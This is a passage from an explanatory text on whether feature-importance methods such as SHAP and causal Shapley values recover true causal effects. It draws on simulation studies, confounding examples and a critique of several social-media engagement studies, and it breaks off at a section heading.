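The estimates come from a transformer trained on simulated causal systems. At each training step, a program generates random systems from 11 families, which include linear and non-linear relationships, mixed variable types and hidden confounders. The program produces a table of observations from each system and calculates the true effects. The transformer is trained to predict these effects from the tables alone. Ideally, its output for a new table is the average effect over all the simulated systems that could have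 produced that table, weighted by how probable each one is. The user doesn't supply a causal graph, but the choice of which systems to simulate is a causal assumption.

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on 500 new simulated systems of each type. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects, for systems with five features. LiNGAM is a family of algorithms that includes DirectLiNGAM.

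| Method | Linear, non-normal noise | Linear, normal noise | Non-linear | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Permutation importance | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

SHAP and permutation importance did no better than each feature's simple correlation with the outcome, and usually did worse. FADO had an advantage because the test systems resembled those it was trained on. Its results were weakest with normally distributed noise and with hidden confounders, where different causal systems can produce the same data.

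The choice of value function can also make a large difference to accuracy. Do-Shapley averages the real outcome, while causal Shapley values average the predictive model's output. Flaxman and colleagues gave both methods the true causal model of each simulated system. Across five families of systems, do-Shapley's scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.52 to 0.77 for causal Shapley values, about as good as simple correlation. The gap likely arose because the predictive models used features that the outcome affects, like reports in the toxicity example.

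FADO ranks effects more accurately than it estimates their size. In simulations where a feature directly caused the outcome, the true effect averaged 1.33 and FADO's estimate averaged 0.66. FADO did detect causes that act through a mediator, as notifications do. One such cause had a true effect of 1.08, which FADO estimated at 0.56 and SHAP at 0.08.

The results on real data are mixed. In a marketing experiment, a retailer randomly sent customers an e-mail or nothing and recorded whether they visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a false feature to the data, made by adding noise to the outcome. SHAP ranked this feature first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, although its true effect was zero. FADO estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01 (interval −0.06 to 0.09), whereas the experiment found an effect of 0.22.

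On data from 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, a similar method in which the user specifies which column is the treatment, reached 0.96. Nothing confounds the treatment in a randomised trial, so estimating effects from trial data is easier than from platform logs.

### Hidden interest and homophily in platform data

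Researchers who want to use these methods on platform logs first need a causal graph. The 173 features in the study of brand posts form 14,878 pairs, and no analyst could defend a judgement about each. A partial order is more realistic, with account age before posting habits, for example, and posting habits before the reach of the next post. But having followers encourages people to post, which attracts more followers. Causal Shapley values allow for this mutual influence within a group of features, whereas cc-Shapley and Causal SHAP require graphs without loops. An analyst can remove a loop by measuring the features on several dates, so that January's followers affect February's posts, but this multiplies the number of columns.

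A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. When the platform doesn't record interest, the model of future shares has only one feature, past likes, so only one order is possible. Asymmetric, causal and cc-Shapley values then all give a user with two likes a score of 1.0, as ordinary SHAP does. Adding a rough proxy for interest doesn't solve the problem. Even if an analyst using causal Shapley values correctly declares that the proxy and past likes share a hidden cause, past likes still get 0.67, as under marginal SHAP, because the declaration covers only the links between features, not the link between a feature and the outcome.

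FADO can't resolve this case either. The correlation between past likes and future shares is 0.5, so the standardised effect is 1.0 if likes cause sharing and zero if interest causes both. If the variables are normally distributed, the two possibilities produce identical data. If both were equally common in the training simulations, an ideal version of FADO would estimate 0.5, which is wrong either way. Flaxman and colleagues prove that no method limited to observational data can guarantee a smaller squared error here.

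Homophily can put a false arrow into a learned graph. In the earlier example of Joey and Ian, an unrecorded shared taste makes Joey's past shares predict Ian's future ones even if Joey has no influence on him. The PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden variables, so it would keep the link between them. An analyst who used the order of events to set its direction would then point it from Joey to Ian, wrongly showing social influence.

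cc-Shapley's protection against collider bias doesn't extend to this problem. In a table of pairs of friends, friendship is the collider, but it isn't a column that the analyst can set from outside. It determines which pairs are in the table at all.

Unlike ordinary SHAP, these methods still let readers see the causal assumptions and dispute them. In the notification example, asymmetric Shapley values give notifications 1 and time on the app 0 if notifications come first in the causal order. A reader might object that the app sends more notifications to people who already spend more time on it. Reversing the order gives notifications 0 and time 1. Reporting both results shows that the conclusion depends on which variable affects the other, and the platform's engineers may be able to say which order is right. Marginal SHAP gives notifications 0 in either case, so its scores don't show that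 the causal order is open to dispute.

The advantage disappears if researchers present the scores as causal without publishing the graph. A wrong graph can also be worse than no graph, for example when Causal SHAP gives a score of zero to a real cause because a statistical test missed a weak link.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, in which the analyst names one treatment and lists the covariates that might confound it, and the method divides the confounding among them. Suppose users whose friends shared a link share it 10 percentage points more often than other users, and adjusting for all recorded covariates reduces the difference to 4 points. ConfoundingSHAP divides the 6-point reduction among the covariates, perhaps 4 to past activity and 2 to the topics a user follows. Brockschmidt and colleagues state that this requires the full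 set of covariates to contain every confounder. A critic who suspects that friends have an unrecorded interest in common can therefore challenge this assumption and ask how strong that interest would have to be to account for the 4 points that remain after adjustment.

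## Tests on data whose true effects are known

In a simulation, the analyst knows the true effects because she wrote the rule that produces the outcome. She generates the features, computes the outcome from them, trains a model on the resulting table and compares the model's importance scores with the rule. With real platform data, she may be unable to settle whether friends have an unrecorded interest in common.

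The software guide *Simulation Settings for Feature Importance Methods* includes a very easy case:

Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + 0.5X₃ + noise,

where the features are independent and have a variance of 1. By the earlier formula for linear models, an accurate model should give them permutation importances of about 8, 2 and 0.5, and any sensible method should rank them in that order. Other simulations add complications such as correlated features, so that researchers can trace a wrong ranking to its cause.

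The analyst also has to decide what counts as the right answer. She could use each feature's weight in the rule, or the score she gets by applying the same method to the rule instead of to a trained model. To get the causal effect, she has to set the feature to a new value, rerun the simulation and see how the outcome changes.

### Simulations without hidden causes

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024, expanded in 2026), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 181 published studies and tested SHAP on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features, and the rule for the outcome contained 0, 5 or 10 squared terms and 0, 5 or 10 products of two features. One pair of features had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1, and all the other features were independent. Wang and colleagues gave each term a random weight between −1 and 1, then set the outcome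 to 1 if the weighted terms plus a little noise added up to more than zero, and to 0 otherwise.

The outcome depended only on features in the table and noise. There was no hidden trait like the interest in politics in the earlier examples, and no feature was a consequence of the outcome. Any errors in the scores therefore have a cause other than hidden confounding.

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained several types of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and kept the most accurate one. They then checked its SHAP values for direction and strength.

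Direction alignment measures whether SHAP values move the right way. The researchers raise or lower one feature of a case by up to three standard deviations and leave the other features alone. The feature's SHAP value matches the outcome under the true rule if both rise, both fall or both stay nearly constant. The score is the proportion of comparisons that match, so guessing would give about 0.5.

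Strength alignment measures whether the features are in the right order. It is the rank correlation between two lists, one ordered by the trained model's mean absolute SHAP values and the other by the mean absolute SHAP values of the true rule:

1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / (d(d² − 1)),

where d is the number of features. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If a ranking of ten features puts the most important one last and keeps the others in order, it scores 1 − 6 × 90/990 = 0.45. Because the right answer is itself a SHAP ranking, this test doesn't examine whether SHAP is a good definition of importance. It examines whether a trained model gets the same SHAP ranking as a perfect model would.

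On average, SHAP did well on both measures, and better than LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to similar cases. But both distributions had long tails of poor results. On the worst datasets, SHAP's rank correlation fell to about 0.5, and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A researcher with one real dataset can't tell from the averages whether hers is one of those with poor results.

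Wang and colleagues identify correlation between features as the main cause of the errors. Squared terms and products also lowered the scores, but the researchers consider the practical effect limited. Correlation mattered this much even though each dataset had at most one correlated pair.

Part of the explanation may be that a third of the datasets have a correlation of 1, which makes one feature an exact copy of another. The rule gives the two copies separate weights, but a model can learn only the sum of these weights from the data. Suppose that the copies have weights of 0.9 and −0.8, the largest in size among 20 features in a rule without squares or products. Their contributions nearly cancel, so a model can predict well while hardly using either copy. If it ranks them last and all the others in the right order, the rank correlation is 0.46. A single pair of copies can thus produce a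 score as low as the worst ones in the study, and no method could correct this error from the data alone.

In a smaller example from the same paper, Wang and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to download an app, with a rule that gave privacy concern a weight of −2.0, technical skill 1.2 and peer influence 0.8, all on standardised features. SHAP nevertheless ranked peer influence first. Privacy concern and technical skill had a correlation of about 0.63 and opposite effects, so their contributions probably offset each other in the data. Peer influence was independent of the other features, so its contribution was not offset in this way.

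Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes 500 simulations with a simple linear rule. Once the features were correlated, explanation methods often failed to recover the true ranking and could place even important predictors far from their correct rank. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods and found that correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did.

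When permutation importance is wrong, its scores are usually too high. Borgonovo and colleagues found that it matched the theoretical values for every feature and model when two features were independent. When they raised the correlation between the two to 0.9, it gave higher scores than the versions restricted to avoid impossible cases. *TRIP* (2025) reports the same inflation for two features that depend on each other but have no ordinary correlation, so a table of correlation coefficients won't always reveal the problem.

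Wang and colleagues trained boosted trees with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent on each dataset, and SHAP's direction score improved by about 0.10 on average for every additional five percentage points of accuracy. Quadrupling the number of background cases used to compute the SHAP values made no significant difference, so the errors came mainly from the trained models and not from the sampling. But even highly accurate models sometimes gave wrong rankings, because different models can reach the same accuracy.

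### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Wang and colleagues compared the ten most accurate models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within 3 per cent of one another. These models are a small sample of the Rashomon set described earlier. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10 per cent of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Some features varied much more. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

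Wang and colleagues then asked whether agreement among the ten models indicates that their scores are correct. They used two measures of agreement, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP rankings and the share of cases for which two models predict the same outcome. The table shows how closely each measure tracked SHAP's alignment with the truth across the datasets.

| What the models agree on | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with correct direction |
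|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Analysts can compare feature rankings across models on real data, since this check doesn't require knowing the true rule. If ten accurate models rank the features very differently, a single model's ranking deserves little trust. Agreement on the ranking is much weaker evidence of whether each feature raises or lowers the outcome.

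Agreement between models also can't rule out hidden confounding, which these simulations didn't include. In the earlier example with unrecorded interest, past likes are the only recorded feature, so every accurate model relies on them. Ten models would therefore agree perfectly on the importance of past likes, even though past likes have no effect.

Averaging the ten models' scores does not reliably correct the errors. Wang and colleagues write in their main text that averaging improved SHAP's direction scores, but they report in their appendix that it significantly lowered them. They conclude in both places that averaging doesn't remove the errors.

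Unstable rankings are also easy to find in real data, where researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the true effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a test with 50 models of a breast cancer dataset. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Three other pairs, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, swapped places 28 to 42 per cent of the time.

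*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the 10,000 best trees, and found them closely similar in only five datasets. The top five features were more stable, with at least 80 per cent overlap in 19 datasets. The ranking from the best 100 trees was close to the ranking from all 10,000 in 17 datasets. A modest number of models may therefore be enough to reveal most of the disagreement, at least for small trees.

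*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to data that lack an important variable. Suppose the missing variable is whether a user is interested in politics. The model that best predicts interested users from the recorded features differs from the one that best predicts everyone else. Each would make more errors than the best overall model if applied to all users. If an analyst can put an upper limit on those errors, both models must belong to the set of all models within that limit. She can then report the lowest and highest importance of a feature in this larger set, with allowances for sampling error and for differences between the two groups.

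Donnelly and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets, on criminal reoffending, student dropout, loan repayment and wine quality. They split each dataset in half, fitted a different decision tree to each half and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. They hid which half each case came from. The method's ranges contained the true importance in more than the intended 80 per cent of trials. However, they gave the method the correct error limit, which an analyst with real data would have to guess.

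They also applied the method to the real loan data. The share of a borrower's accounts with an outstanding balance seemed important when it was the only feature, but not after the researchers added others. An external credit score stayed important in every near-optimal model. But when the researchers allowed models with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the best one, they could include a model that didn't need the credit score. These ranges describe how much the best possible predictor would rely on a feature, so a high minimum wouldn't show that changing the feature changes the outcome.

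A test inside a language model suggests that agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than agreement between models. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive. They scored 116 features with SHAP and two methods based on the slope of the classifier's output. They then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's output shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". For the non-linear classifier, the methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with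 the size of the measured effects. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores described the classifier, while the interventions changed GPT-2, so all three methods could agree about the classifier and still be wrong about GPT-2. The test covered one model, one layer and one task, and 116 features are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

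### The customer-retention simulation

Dillon and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription company and include hidden causes, which Wang and colleagues left out. The company records eight features of each customer but not how much they need the product or how many bugs they encounter, although both affect whether they renew. The article includes the simulation code, so readers can find a feature's causal effect by fixing its value and rerunning the simulation.

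Dillon and colleagues trained boosted trees on the eight features. Discounts, advertising and reported bugs had the highest SHAP importance, and all three scores were misleading.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Unrecorded need |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Unrecorded need |
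| Advertising | None | Positive | Overlap with usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Credit shared with customer interactions |
| Economy | Positive | About right | No important overlap or confounding |

The model gives discounts the wrong sign because the sales staff give larger ones to customers who need the product less. In the code, an extra ten percentage points of discount adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal when everything else is fixed. But by a linear approximation, customers with a discount ten points larger have about 0.65 standard deviations less need for the product, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.8. The model's inputs include the discount but not the need, so it gives the discount a large negative effect.

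A platform could create the same pattern by sending reminders mainly to users who are losing interest. A model trained on its logs would then predict less posting from users who get more reminders, even if every reminder slightly increased posting.

Need for the product also explains the result for reported bugs, as described earlier. In this simulation, encountering a bug actually makes renewal slightly less likely.

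Advertising has a different problem, because all of its confounders are in the data. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or whose product had a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often. The training of boosted trees favours simple models, so the model uses advertising as a summary of usage and upgrades. Unlike the result for bugs, this one looks plausible, so a company might act on it before discovering the mistake.

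### What double machine learning repairs

Dillon and colleagues correct the estimate for advertising with double machine learning, a method for estimating one feature's effect while adjusting for recorded confounders:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and test whether the leftover variation in advertising predicts the leftover variation in renewal.

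If advertising affected renewal, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades predict should renew more often than predicted. They don't, and the method correctly finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The method works here because the simulation varies advertising slightly at random between otherwise similar customers. If usage and upgrades determined advertising exactly, no variation would be left to test.

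When Dillon and colleagues apply the same method to discounts, it still estimates a large negative effect. The models can't adjust for need, because the data don't include it. The same problem affects the estimate for reported bugs. Dillon and colleagues conclude that these cases require some source of randomness, such as an experiment that assigns discounts by lottery.

In the simulation's code, each sales call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27 in total. Only 0.04 of this is direct, while 0.11 comes from additional interactions with the company and 0.13 from the customer's increased need for the product. Adjusting for interactions would remove their part of the effect, so the analyst has to leave that feature out of the model to estimate the total. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true total. This works here because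 the simulation assigns sales calls at random.

The analyst therefore needs to know which features are confounders and which are consequences of the feature she is studying. Dillon and colleagues suggest checking which recorded features overlap. This would correctly flag usage and upgrades as features she may need to adjust for when studying advertising. But the check can't detect confounders that weren't recorded. Discounts and reported bugs had the most serious confounding, even though they were fairly independent of the other recorded features.

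They also recommend adjusting for a feature when in doubt, because too much adjustment tends to hide effects, whereas too little tends to create false ones. The earlier toxicity example is an exception, because adjusting for user reports creates a false link between visibility and toxicity.

Running double machine learning on every column doesn't avoid these decisions. When Flaxman and colleagues did this on simulated systems, the estimates correlated with the true effects at only 0.38 to 0.57, about the same as SHAP. The method was designed for one chosen treatment and a defensible list of confounders.

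### How common the errors are in real behaviour

Simulations can show that an error occurs and why, but not how often it occurs on real platforms, because the share of bad results depends on the settings the researchers chose. A third of Wang and colleagues' datasets had an exact copy of a feature, which an analyst would normally notice and delete. But no dataset had more than one correlated pair, whereas platform tables often have clusters of related activity counts. The simulated outcomes also contained very little noise. Human behaviour is much harder to predict, and Wang and colleagues argue that noise allows more models to tie for the best accuracy. SHAP could therefore do better or worse on platform data than it did in their tests.

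The size of the confounding in the retention example is also a choice. If need for the product mattered a thirtieth as much, the positive effect of discounts would outweigh the confounding, and the model could get the sign right. The simulation doesn't show how strongly a shared interest or a habit affects what real users post.

Researchers can make a simulation more realistic by starting with real features, as Donnelly and colleagues did. The correlations between features are then realistic, but the researchers still have to invent the rule for the outcome. For a model of link sharing, they would have to decide how much of a user's sharing comes from the influence of a friend's post and how much from what the two have in common.

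## What attribution studies of social platforms report, and how they are read

Researchers who study a real platform have no known rule to check their scores against, but they still have to say what a ranking of features means. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 show how they do this. Four were mentioned earlier: Verdolotti and colleagues on misinformation spreaders, *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* on brands, *The First Mass Protest on Threads* on Taiwan's Bluebird movement, and *AraEngage* on Arabic news. The fifth, *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video* (Zha and Chang, 2026), studies TikTok videos about social anxiety.

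In the table, R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. LightGBM and CatBoost are programs for gradient boosting.

| Study | Data | Model and accuracy | Highest-ranked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdolotti and colleagues | 371,586 retweets among 51,962 Twitter users, 2020–21 | Random forest, ranking score 0.904 out of 1 | Past reposts of low-credibility links |
| *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* | 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands | LightGBM, R² 0.82 | Departures from the brand's usual style (51% of total importance) |
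| Zha and Chang | 162,965 TikTok videos, 2020–24 | CatBoost, no accuracy figure | Real-looking footage (positive), special effects (negative) |
| *The First Mass Protest on Threads* | 62,321 posts, 2024–25 | CatBoost, R² 0.42 for likes | Type of post, with commemorations highest |
| *AraEngage* | 10,000 Facebook posts from 2,451 pages, 2023–24 | Random forest, R² 0.38 | Religious expressions |

### Past reposts and future reposts

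Verdolotti and colleagues give each Twitter user six scores for past behaviour, such as how many low-credibility posts the user reshared and how widely others reshared the user's own. A random forest then predicts how much the user will later contribute to spreading such posts. The forest scores 0.904 on a measure that compares the predicted order of users with the actual order and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. A single formula, based on how consistently a user's own posts attract reshares, scores 0.868.

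The count of past reposts has the highest SHAP importance. The researchers call this somewhat unexpected, since they thought users who write viral posts would matter most, and they conclude that it "underscores the critical role of amplifiers". A simpler explanation is that their outcome counts every low-credibility reshare a user takes part in, as author or resharer. Each reshare adds one to an author's total and one to a resharer's, so users' own reposts make up half of the outcome across the whole network. For a user who only reposts, the model is predicting the next repost count from the last one.

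A user's repost count can stay high because of her politics, the hours she spends on Twitter or software that reposts automatically. None of these explanations requires one repost to lead to another.

The importance of past reposts also varies with a user's rank. For the ten highest-ranked users, the model relies mainly on how widely others reshare their posts. Past reposts become the most important feature between ranks 100 and 1,000. A summary over all users mostly reflects the many ordinary resharers, so its top feature differs from the one that identifies the accounts a moderator would look at first.

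In their abstract, the researchers present the SHAP analysis as insight into "the key factors driving misinformation propagation". They suggest that platforms might scrutinise the highest-ranked users more closely and use share limits or warning prompts for those lower down. The ranking is good evidence about whom to watch, but not about the effects of share limits or prompts, because the study doesn't compare users who faced them with users who didn't.

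The researchers also estimate what moderation could achieve by removing users in the predicted order and deleting every reshare connected with them. Removing the top ten eliminates 45.8 per cent of the low-credibility reshares in the test period. They acknowledge that removing one user may change how others behave, but still call the estimate conservative. It will be too high if the people who reshared those ten users' posts would have found the same links elsewhere.

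### Recognising the brand

In the furniture study, the researchers add up each post's reactions, five times its comments and ten times its shares, and predict the logarithm of the total. Their model explains 82 per cent of the variance. A model given only the brand that published the post explains 69 per cent. The images, text and timing therefore add about 0.13 to R², which is about two-fifths of the variance that brand leaves unexplained.

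The 53 features in the highest-scoring group, "historical posting patterns", measure how far a post departs from the brand's own average, for example in its number of hashtags. Despite the group's name, they don't measure how well the brand's earlier posts did.

The most likely non-causal reason for the group's high score is that these features identify the brand. If a post has eight hashtags, three more than its brand's average, the brand must average five. A model given both the count and the difference can recover that average, and a few such averages would be enough to tell many of the 162 brands apart. Shuffling the differences would then remove information about which brand published the post, so the model's error would rise sharply even if departing from a brand's usual style had no effect on engagement.

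The researchers checked whether differences between brands explained their result by subtracting each brand's average from both engagement and the deviation features. The association remained, but the correlation was 0.047, which accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the variance.

Their advice on hashtags shows how hard it is to turn such scores into recommendations. They report that engagement is positively associated with the raw number of hashtags and negatively associated with the number relative to the brand's norm. They conclude that "using hashtags is generally beneficial" but that sharp departures from the brand's style are not. But adding a hashtag raises both features. Suppose the model adds 0.02 to predicted engagement for each hashtag and subtracts 0.05 for each standard deviation above the brand's average. For a brand whose hashtag counts have a standard deviation of 2, one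 more hashtag changes the prediction by 0.02 − 0.05/2 = −0.005. For a brand with a standard deviation of 4, the change is +0.0075. The signs of the two scores therefore don't determine whether a brand should use more hashtags, even if the model is right about causes.

The positive sign is uncertain because the researchers take a feature's direction from the sign of its mean SHAP value. In a linear model, marginal SHAP values average zero over the background cases whatever the feature's weight, so the sign of the mean does not show the feature's direction. The colours in a beeswarm plot are a better guide, and the researchers use them for the hashtag count relative to the brand's norm.

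Paid promotion could also account for some of the content scores. Brands can pay Facebook to show a post to more people, and the data don't record which posts they promoted. If brands mostly pay to promote sales announcements, and these contain more capital letters and images, both features will predict engagement without affecting it. The researchers mention unrecorded promotion as a limitation.

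Just before their recommendations, they also say that the advice rests on predictive associations and that managers should treat it as suggestions worth testing. But in the abstract, where many readers will look first, they call the features "drivers" of engagement.

### Content scores without the account

A post's reach depends heavily on who publishes it, but the TikTok and Threads studies describe no feature for an account's follower count. Zha and Chang searched for videos using terms for social anxiety and took five frames from each. They had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, rate the frames, captions and transcripts for qualities such as humour, advice and special effects. Boosted trees then predicted the number of views from these ratings, facial expressions and the sound.

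Real-looking footage had the highest positive score among the visual features, and special effects had the most negative. Informative videos scored higher than emotionally supportive ones. Happy and neutral faces had clearly positive scores, while the scores for caption and speech sentiment were scattered around zero.

Therapists, clinics and established creators may post more polished, informative videos with a smiling presenter, and they probably have more followers. If so, the model attributes views that came from followers to the polish and the smile. The videos also span five years, so older ones have had longer to collect views, and styles have changed over that time.

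Zha and Chang write that happy and neutral faces seem to "predict" higher viewership. Later in the same discussion of results, they write that facial expressions "produce unambiguous influence on virality". They then suggest that visual warmth may matter more than text in peer support and mental health campaigns. They list three limitations, none of which concerns confounding.

Their conclusion that audiences favour authenticity also goes beyond what they measured. They asked the language model whether a frame was probably a real photo or AI-generated, but real footage can still strike viewers as staged.

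In the Threads study, the type of post was the best predictor of likes. Commemorative posts had the highest category mean, ahead of personal testimony, news and calls to action. Commemorations tend to appear on anniversaries and protest milestones, when more people are reading about the movement and any post might collect more likes. Prominent activists may also write more of them than other users do. The text features cover topic, tone, party and type of post, but the researchers don't describe any features for the author's following or the day's traffic. They still introduce the SHAP values as a way to find the variables "driving virality".

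The researchers also infer that the platform's ranking algorithm favours posts attacking the president's party, the DPP, because these received 28 per cent more views than posts attacking the opposition KMT. However, the sample contains about 35 per cent more anti-DPP posts than anti-KMT posts (14.3 per cent of all posts, against 10.6 per cent). If the view figures are totals, as the comparison with post numbers suggests, the average anti-DPP post received about 5 per cent fewer views than the average anti-KMT post.

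*AraEngage* uses the same kind of model and describes its results as associations. Its researchers divide engagement by the page's follower count, which partly corrects for audience size. Religious expressions rank first, and the researchers offer several explanations that don't involve persuasion. Their search terms also brought in congratulations, condolences and prayers, which tend to attract friendly reactions. Their list of religious words includes Jerusalem and al-Aqsa, which often appear in political news, and a word for religion that can also mean debt. They write that a SHAP value does not describe "the effect of editing a post", and they give publishers no advice on wording.

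They treat low scores with the same care. Calls to action scored close to zero, but the feature also counts many posts that contain no call to action. In Arabic written without short vowels, the command "express!" looks identical to the preposition "via", which occurs 845 times in the data. The low score is therefore not evidence that calls to action fail.

Two of their analyses give opposite results for message length. Posts of 300 to 500 characters and posts of more than 1,000 have the highest raw engagement, but the SHAP values associate short posts with higher predicted engagement. The raw averages are unadjusted, while the model predicts engagement per follower and accounts for page category and other features. One possible explanation is that large pages publish longer posts. The researchers say their evidence can't show which difference between the analyses causes the reversal, and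 that neither result establishes what would happen if an editor shortened a post.

### Why past behaviour ranks so high

When a table includes an account's own record, that record usually ranks at or near the top. To see why, suppose a user's weekly number of shares, measured as a departure from the average, is the sum of ten stable causes and random variation. The causes are independent of one another, and each has a variance of 0.1 and an effect of 1 per unit. The random variation has a variance of 1 and is independent from week to week.

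The platform has recorded only one of the ten causes, C, which might be how many notifications the user receives. It has also recorded P, her average weekly sharing over the past ten weeks. P has a variance of 1.1, and the best prediction of next week's shares is

0.9P + 0.1C.

By the earlier formula for linear models, the permutation importances are

P: 2 × 0.9² × 1.1 = 1.78

C: 2 × 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.002.

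In this example, past sharing has an importance score nearly 900 times as high as that of notifications, even though it has no effect on next week's sharing. One more unit of notifications would raise next week's sharing by 1.

Past sharing scores high because it combines the influence of all ten causes, including the nine that nobody recorded. Notifications score low because past sharing already reflects most of their influence. If the analyst removed past sharing from the table, the importance of notifications would rise to 0.2. With a hundred weeks of records instead of ten, it would fall below 0.0001, because the more accurately the data capture users' habits, the lower the score of any single cause of those habits.

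Past behaviour can also be a cause. If sharing becomes a habit, a platform that limits sharing this month may also reduce it next month. But the high score for past behaviour is not evidence of habit, since a stable trait would produce it too.

An account's record helps a platform decide which users to watch, but seldom what to change, because last month's reposts can't be undone. The platform can change the share button, the notifications or the order of the feed, but these may be missing from the dataset or the same for everyone in it. Leaving the record out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because the importance scores of content features can then reflect differences between accounts.

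Early popularity works similarly. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes tests by Shulman and colleagues on Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter. Models had to tell more popular items from less popular ones, in samples balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. Using only the time an item took to reach its first five adopters, they classified more than 70 per cent of items correctly on every platform, and up to 83 per cent on Twitter. Models with all the features did only slightly better.

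The review concludes that predictability depends mainly on early momentum, not on the intrinsic quality of the content. Quality may still have a substantial effect. A good song may reach its first five listeners sooner because it is good, in which case speed is a mediator and the scores attribute quality's effect to it. Speed also depends on how many followers the first person to post the song has. An artist can't learn from this finding how to get a fast start.

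### How accuracy limits the lesson

Researchers were debating how well social outcomes can be predicted before these studies appeared. In 2016, Martin, Hofman and colleagues used Twitter data to argue that the size of a cascade (a chain of reposts) is partly unpredictable, even with very good information about the post and its author. In 2020, Salganik and colleagues reported on a competition in which many research teams used the same detailed records of families to predict outcomes such as school grades. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

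Part of the difficulty is chance. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes an experiment that placed the same cultural products in several parallel worlds with identical starting conditions. People could influence others in their own world but not in the other worlds. A product's success depended partly on its quality and partly on how early choices happened to accumulate, which no description of the product could have predicted.

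A newer study also suggests that forecasts made early in a cascade can achieve only limited accuracy. In *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026) observed 1,774 retweet cascades for 30 minutes each and predicted how much more each would grow. Predictions based on the number of tweets and retweets so far had an R² of 0.307. Adding measures of how the retweets were spread over time and across the generations of the cascade raised it only to 0.323. The average error fell by 2.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.4 to 5.2, so the true improvement could be zero.

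The added measures seemed more useful for the 97 busiest cascades in the test set, where R² rose from 0.248 to 0.395, but the interval for the reduction in error again included zero (−1.9 to 23.9 per cent).

This R² of 0.32 isn't directly comparable with the 0.82 in the brand study. Gupta and colleagues kept all cascades about the same claim in either the training or the test data, and they left out the growth they had already observed. The brand study split posts at random, so a brand could appear in both sets and the model could use brand-specific patterns from training to predict the test posts. Much of the gap in accuracy may come from this difference in test difficulty.

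A model can also score well on some measures of accuracy when it has learned almost nothing. *EngageTriBoost* (Cho, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) predicted how many messages each of 1,673 students would post when offered online counselling in a trial. The model was right 84 per cent of the time, but most students never posted, so a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting no messages for nearly everyone. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks students who post above those who don't, was 0.52, with a margin of error of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

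Cho and colleagues nevertheless interpret the model's SHAP values in detail. Being female ranked first, followed by several alcohol-use features. They state that SHAP values reflect associations, not causal effects, but also describe "primary drivers" of the predictions and "actionable insights" for designing mental health services. Because the model's ROC-AUC is so close to that of guessing, its SHAP values are weak evidence even of association.

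A model therefore needs reasonable accuracy before its ranking is worth reading, but accuracy beyond that level gives little information about which features a platform could use to change behaviour. In the furniture study, for example, most of the accuracy comes from brand identity, which a brand cannot change.

### The review of 181 business papers

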